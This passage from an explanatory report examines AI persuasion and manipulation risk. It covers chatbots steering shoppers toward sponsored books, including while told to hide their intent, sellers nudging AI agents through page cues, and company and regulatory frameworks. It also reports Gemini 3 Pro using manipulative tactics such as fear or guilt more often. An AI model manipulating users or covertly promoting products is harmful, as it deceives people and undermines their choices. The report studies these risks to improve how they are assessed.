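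This influence would last until people switched assistants or started overruling them. The figure of 600 is invented, and the real one could be much lower. In the American pension plans, most employees refused the first automatic increase in their contributions.

Approving an AI's suggestions may eventually change people's minds too. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even though people had final approval.

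### How far can a shopping assistant steer people?

The best experiment on commercial steering is Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). They had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

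| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one | Average accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

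Listing the sponsored books first in the chat had little effect, and the difference between that and the search engine could be due to chance. Most of the effect came from what the chatbot said about the books. Labels and a warning reduced the effect by only 5.7 points, which could also be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made it less persuasive, but it still persuaded far more people than placement alone did.

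People had little at stake, though, and might resist more when choosing a mortgage. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take $1 instead, and in every group more than 60% took the dollar. Those who had talked with a persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep their book as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points.

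The experiment measured one choice by people who were actively browsing. It shows that a chatbot can persuade people to choose a product, and that putting a product first in a list has little effect by itself. It doesn't show what happens when an agent buys its own first choice unless the user objects. That would be a much stronger default, but this is still an inference from older research on pensions and similar choices.

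Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) analysed browsing, search and conversation records from people who had agreed to share them. It reports that assistants can move people towards brands they had not engaged with before. The researchers didn't control which brands the assistants named, so some of these people may already have been looking for such a product.

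### Who steers the assistant?

Sellers can also try to influence the agent instead of its user. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a way to test this on a mock shopping page. Researchers shuffle eight products, vary their prices and ratings, and attach tags such as "Sponsored" or "Only 3 Remaining", then measure how much each feature changes what the agent buys.

AI agents are easy to sway. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which altered real web pages before agents saw them, reports that ratings, prices, product order and nudges strongly and systematically biased the agents' choices. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that agents tend to accept defaults, as people do. When set to reason more, they were much less likely to accept defaults but more likely to follow cues about what other people choose.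 A shop could therefore change what someone buys by nudging their agent, without the person seeing the nudge.

Delegating choices to an AI can change people's behaviour even if nobody is trying to steer it. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared people's own choices with the choices a generic AI agent made for them. The agent's choices were far less distinctive (d = −2.20). If people accept such choices, they may end up watching more popular films without coming to prefer them. The size of this effect depends on how often they overrule the agent, and someone who has stopped browsing may not know what they would have picked instead.

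## What should an assessment of manipulation risk measure?

A company about to release a model can't know how millions of people will respond to it over several years, so it has to judge the risk of manipulation from tests. Developers disagree about which tests are worth running.

### How companies and regulators assess manipulation now

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April, lists manipulation among the capabilities that could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the framework's threshold for manipulation if, as people interact with it, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations. The change must also be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

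Google DeepMind (2025) announced this threshold that September and still calls it exploratory because research on severe manipulation is at an early stage. The company argues against very costly security for such a model because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. The April revision added lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm from weapons and from models that evade human control, though none for manipulation. Google leaves lesser harms to its other safety practices.

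The framework sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", so the company's own experts decide whether a model has met it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, criticises this reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability.

The European Union's AI Act defines the problem by its outcome. Article 5 bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban is meant to protect people's ability to make their own decisions, and the harm condition helps keep ordinary advertising outside it. But as Akbulut and colleagues point out, the condition also makes a manipulative technique legal under Article 5 if it is not likely to cause significant harm.

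The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI. The code calls for developers of the most capable models to assess four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. The manipulation risk it covers is influence over large populations or over people who make high-stakes decisions.

OpenAI has moved away from testing for persuasion. It listed persuasion among four tracked risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, but dropped it in April 2025. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

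OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't fit these criteria, without explaining which ones it failed. The bar for severity is high. An AI-run fraud that took $10,000 from each victim would need 20 million victims to do $200 billion of damage. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and it kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe quoted by Fortune (2025), thought the company might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

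OpenAI addressed manipulation risk again in 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in Europe and California. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the code's other three risks, but not of manipulation, and has set no levels of manipulative capability that would trigger safeguards. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release deals with risks such as influence operations better than testing before release. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its safety work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting that framework in August, but a model's skill at cyber attacks prompted the rewrite.

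Anthropic studied persuasion early but did not make the release of its models depend on how persuasive they were. In its 2024 study *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models*, people rated their support for a claim before and after reading a short argument for it. Arguments by the company's best model at the time changed their ratings about as much as arguments by human writers. In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but made no commitments about it, because the company thought the capability was not yet well enough understood.

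Some tests involve no people. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a word game in which one model has 15 turns to trick another into saying a secret codeword. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, and xAI concluded that it did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. But its predecessor, Grok 4, won only 13% and still raised people's support for policies by an average of 11.8 points in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments. A low score in the word game is therefore weak evidence that a model can't persuade people.

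Other tests check whether a model will attempt to persuade people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025 several leading models, including Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly always complied with requests to argue for conspiracy theories or controversial views. They complied less often when the topic was clearly harmful. Such tests are useful for checking a company's safeguards, but a model that attempts to persuade people may still be unconvincing.

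### How long does the effect have to last?

Some harms occur only if the influence behind them lasts for years, but for others a few minutes is enough. The evidence that AI's effects fade is therefore reassuring only about the harms that depend on lasting influence.

| Harm | How long the influence must last | Does fading protect people? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a fraudulent payment or giving away a password | Minutes | No |
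| Voting differently | From the conversation until the vote | Only if the conversation comes well before the vote |
| Signing a bad contract that allows two weeks to cancel | Two weeks | Yes, if people change their minds in time |
| Giving up a long-term medicine | Months | Yes, unless harm comes quickly |
| Adopting an extreme worldview | Years | Yes, unless the contact continues |

Suppose an AI persuades 100 people to transfer their savings to a fraudster, and a month later only 40 of them still believe the story. The persistence share is 40%, but all 100 have lost their money, so the harm is the same as if they all still believed it.

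Elections fall in between. In the American voter experiment, about a third of the shift in candidate preference remained after more than a month. Because the effect fades, a conversation in September would influence the vote much less than one on the eve of the election, and a campaign can choose when to send its messages.

An extreme worldview does harm only if it lasts, or if it leads to an irreversible act before it fades. In the expert comparison, about 14% of the AI's effect remained at the ten-month follow-up. This is reassuring about single conversations, but less so about an assistant or companion that someone talks to every day, because each conversation could renew the effect.

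Google DeepMind's argument that manipulation is slow is therefore reasonable for propaganda but weak for fraud or for persuading an official to approve something dangerous, where the AI needs to succeed only once, with one person. A fraudulent payment can also meet OpenAI's requirement that a harm be immediate, although a single payment falls far below its severity threshold.

Rules can change how long persuasion has to last. If a bank holds an unusual payment for 24 hours, the fraudster has to keep the victim convinced for a day instead of a minute. Nobody has measured how much AI persuasion fades in the first day, so it's unclear how many victims would change their minds during the hold. The delay also gives them time to talk to someone else.

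### What should the tests include?

Many harms consist of a single act, so an assessment has to measure what people do. Opinions are a poor substitute, since in the first petition experiment the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures. Measuring one easy act is not enough either, because people who will sign a petition may not hand over money. A good assessment would include an act that requires people to give something up, such as money, and one that they can only complete days later. Where possible, it would check bank records or registers instead of asking people what they did.

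To measure slower harms, researchers need to follow people for months, which takes far more participants than measuring an immediate effect. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 100 people in each group are enough to detect a 10-point effect reliably. Detecting a 2-point effect, roughly what remained of the AI's influence after ten months, takes about 2,450 in each group. Adjusting for people's initial ratings would reduce both numbers. A trial with only enough people to detect the immediate effect will probably miss the smaller one at follow-up, and its organisers may wrongly conclude that the effect has gone.

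Some participants should be people who aren't paid to listen, and the results should count everyone the AI contacted, including those who never replied.

The average effect can also be small when a few people are seriously harmed. Suppose 5% of users are in financial distress, and a manipulative AI raises the share of them who fall for a scam from 5% to 25% but has no effect on other users. The average effect across all users is then 1 percentage point.

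| Who takes part | Effect of the AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of users | 1 percentage point | About 8,100 |
| Only users in financial distress | 20 percentage points | About 50 |

A trial of 100 carefully chosen people would probably find this effect, which a trial of 1,000 ordinary users would almost certainly miss. The AI Act's list of vulnerabilities, which includes age, disability and social or economic situation, is a sensible guide to whom to recruit. Loneliness and recent bereavement seem worth adding.

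Researchers should also report how widely people's responses vary, and compare this with a control group, because some people's ratings move a lot by chance. If ratings moved by 30 points or more for 8% of the people who talked with the AI and 5% of the control group, the AI probably accounts for only about 3 of these large shifts per 100 people.

Researchers can learn little from a single conversation about an assistant that people use every day, so an assessment should also cover weeks of repeated use, with the memory the AI would have in the finished product. Researchers should keep measuring after the conversations stop, to see whether a belief that built up over a month fades more slowly than one formed in a single chat.

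Finally, researchers should estimate an AI's reach separately from its effect on each person, because reach depends mostly on who is using the AI and how. An assessment could report the effect per person once and work out the consequences for several kinds of user, such as a fraudster, a campaign and the developer.

### One assessment against these requirements

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is one of the more thorough published assessments. Its main test of manipulation involved 610 British adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 421 talked with an AI that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while the other 189 read cards with arguments for or against the same position. Google DeepMind compared how much the two groups changed their opinions and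 how willing they were to sign a petition or donate.

Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures, but not detectably better than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its results were not close to Google DeepMind's alert threshold, which the company sets below the manipulation threshold to give early warning. The company therefore concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation threshold.

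| What an assessment should include | What Google DeepMind did | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Offered people a petition and a donation | Costly or delayed acts |
| Follow-up after months | Measured effects before and after one session | Any later measurement |
| People not paid to listen | Recruited paid volunteers | Ordinary users |
| Spread and vulnerable people | Compared British adults in the two groups | Results for people at particular risk |
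| Repeated use | Had people exchange several messages in one conversation | Weeks of contact |
| Reach | Considered in general terms how manipulation could cause severe harm | An estimate of how many people it would affect |

Google DeepMind's assessment used real people, measured behaviour as well as opinion, and compared the AI with written arguments rather than with no persuasion at all. The xAI word game did none of these things. Google DeepMind also counted manipulative tactics separately. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few openly harmful replies.

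Its main weakness is that it doesn't match the company's own threshold, which concerns high-stakes situations and influence over the course of people's interactions with a model. Signing a petition is not a high-stakes decision, and a single conversation can't show what happens over many. The results are reasonable evidence that Gemini 3 Pro is not dramatically more persuasive than its predecessor in a short political chat, but much weaker evidence about whether it could manipulate people in the situations the threshold describes.

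The test was also too small to rule out effects that matter. If a third of the people who read the cards would sign the petition, the test could reliably detect only an increase of about 12 percentage points or more, even if all 421 people had talked with the same model. In the company's later, much larger study, the signing rate was 5 to 7 points higher with the AI than with the cards.

Finding no detectable difference from the previous model is particularly weak reassurance. If each new model added 4 points to the share of people who sign, a test of this size would usually miss every increase, even though they would total 20 points after five releases. Google DeepMind's comparison with the cards guards against this, as long as the cards and the alert threshold stay the same. The report doesn't give the threshold, so outsiders can't check how far below it the model was.

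Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was told to persuade. This had little effect on the verdict, because the threshold concerns harmful outcomes and Google DeepMind found no sign that the extra tactics made the model more effective. That is a defensible way to judge the risk of large-scale harm. But a model that uses fear or guilt more often to influence people treats them worse, even if they ignore these tactics. Google DeepMind says it will keep monitoring this behaviour.

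The test may also have understated what a determined user could achieve, because a list of manipulative tactics may not be the best way to make a model persuasive. In the large British study, telling models to use facts worked better than any other instruction, and choosing among several drafts of each reply also helped.

Google DeepMind's full study, published in March 2026, has since filled some of the gaps by covering finance and health as well as politics, and by including people in India and the United States. Results in one area or country poorly predicted results in another, which is a reason to doubt any conclusion based on British politics alone. Google DeepMind (2026) argues that measuring both how often a model manipulates and how well the manipulation works will help the company build better safeguards. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test manipulation in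 companionship, romance or mental health, manipulation through voice or video, or highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people. They also didn't study the use of AI to write deceptive material for someone else to spread.

### Two ways to misread the results

An immediate change in opinion can easily cause too much alarm. The AI's 12.9-point effect in the comparison with expert persuaders is a change in paid participants' ratings, measured immediately. It does not show that 13% of ordinary voters would change sides, or that the change in ratings would last.

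False alarms also do harm. Measures of opinion change don't distinguish good arguments from manipulation, so a rule that penalised large shifts would also penalise an AI that corrects false beliefs or explains a vaccine well. A developer could then lower its reported risk by making its model less informative, which would give users worse answers. When Lin and colleagues told chatbots in the Canadian election not to use facts, one became only about a third as effective.

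A small average effect does not rule out serious harm. A campaign's AI may have almost no average effect on the people it texts because hardly anyone replies. That may be good news about elections, but it is weak evidence about a companion app whose users talk to it for an hour a day. An average can also hide severe harm to a few people, since a fraudster who fails with 9,999 people out of 10,000 can still ruin the life of the other one.

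Trials can easily miss harms this rare. If researchers study 10,000 people and nobody comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. (By a standard rule of thumb, when no cases occur among n people, the upper limit of the 95% interval is roughly 3/n.) In an app with 10 million users, that would be 3,000 people. A trial of ordinary size that finds no serious harm therefore can't rule out serious harm to thousands of people, and neither can a low average.

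An assessor can make both mistakes about the same model. For instance, a regulator might restrict the model's political conversations because they caused a large but temporary shift in opinion, and yet let it handle payments because few people in a trial gave money away.

### Are such trials possible before a release?

Companies can object on practical grounds that a ten-month follow-up takes longer than the gap between many releases, so the model might be obsolete by the time the results arrive. OpenAI made a related argument in 2025. It said that because it was releasing models more often, it needed automated tests it could run on each one, with occasional slower, deeper studies to check those tests.

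That combination could also work for manipulation. A company could run the long trial on one model and compare each new model with it in a short test. Suppose the old model moved opinion by 10 points on the day and 1.4 points after ten months. If a new model moves opinion by 12 points on the day, the best guess for its effect after ten months is about 1.7 points. This assumes that both effects fade at the same rate, which might not be true if the new model had a better memory or a more appealing voice. The company would need to repeat the long trial after any such change.

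AI companies could share the cost of long trials of persuasion, as several did for a randomized laboratory trial of Gemini 2.5 Pro. An outside organisation ran that trial, and the companies funded it through an industry body. Google DeepMind considered the trial's early results in its Gemini 3 Pro report when judging whether that model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The ethical objection is harder to answer. Nobody should test whether an AI can talk a bereaved person out of their savings.

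Researchers can study something closer to the real danger without harming participants. They could give each participant an account containing £5 and a password, promise that the money is theirs if they protect it, and have an AI try to get the password. Participants would agree beforehand to possible deception, and everyone would receive the £5 at the end, even if the AI got the password. By varying the amount between £1 and £50, the researchers could see how quickly the AI's success rate falls as people have more to lose. The experiment would still be imperfect, because people may guard £50 less carefully than their savings, but may also be more suspicious in a study than at home.

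For vulnerable people, it may be better to test safeguards than to test attempts to manipulate them. A bank could randomly give some customers a stronger warning or a longer delay before unusual payments, while everyone else kept the usual safeguards. If those customers lost less to AI-assisted fraud than the others, the bank would have learned something about both the danger and the remedy without exposing anyone to extra risk.

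OpenAI prefers monitoring partly because of the same difficulties. Monitoring can reveal real misuse that no ethics committee would allow in an experiment. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company traced a set of ChatGPT accounts to an operation promoting a fake think tank. The campaign was elaborate but seems to have reached relatively small audiences. Such investigations can roughly estimate reach, which laboratory experiments can't, but they don't measure how many readers changed their minds, and they begin after the misuse has started.

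A company could learn more by combining monitoring with an experiment. When it introduces a feature such as long-term memory, it could withhold the feature from a random 5% of the users who agree to take part. Over several months, it could ask both groups about their beliefs, how much they rely on the AI and whether they have lost money to a scam, and compare the answers. This would measure the feature's effect on people who use the AI repeatedly and are not paid to listen to it, although people who agree to share this information may be less vulnerable than those who refuse.

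If anyone can download a model, its developer can't see how people use it, withhold a feature from some of them or close a fraudster's account. Developers of such models need to test them before release, because they can't take them back afterwards.
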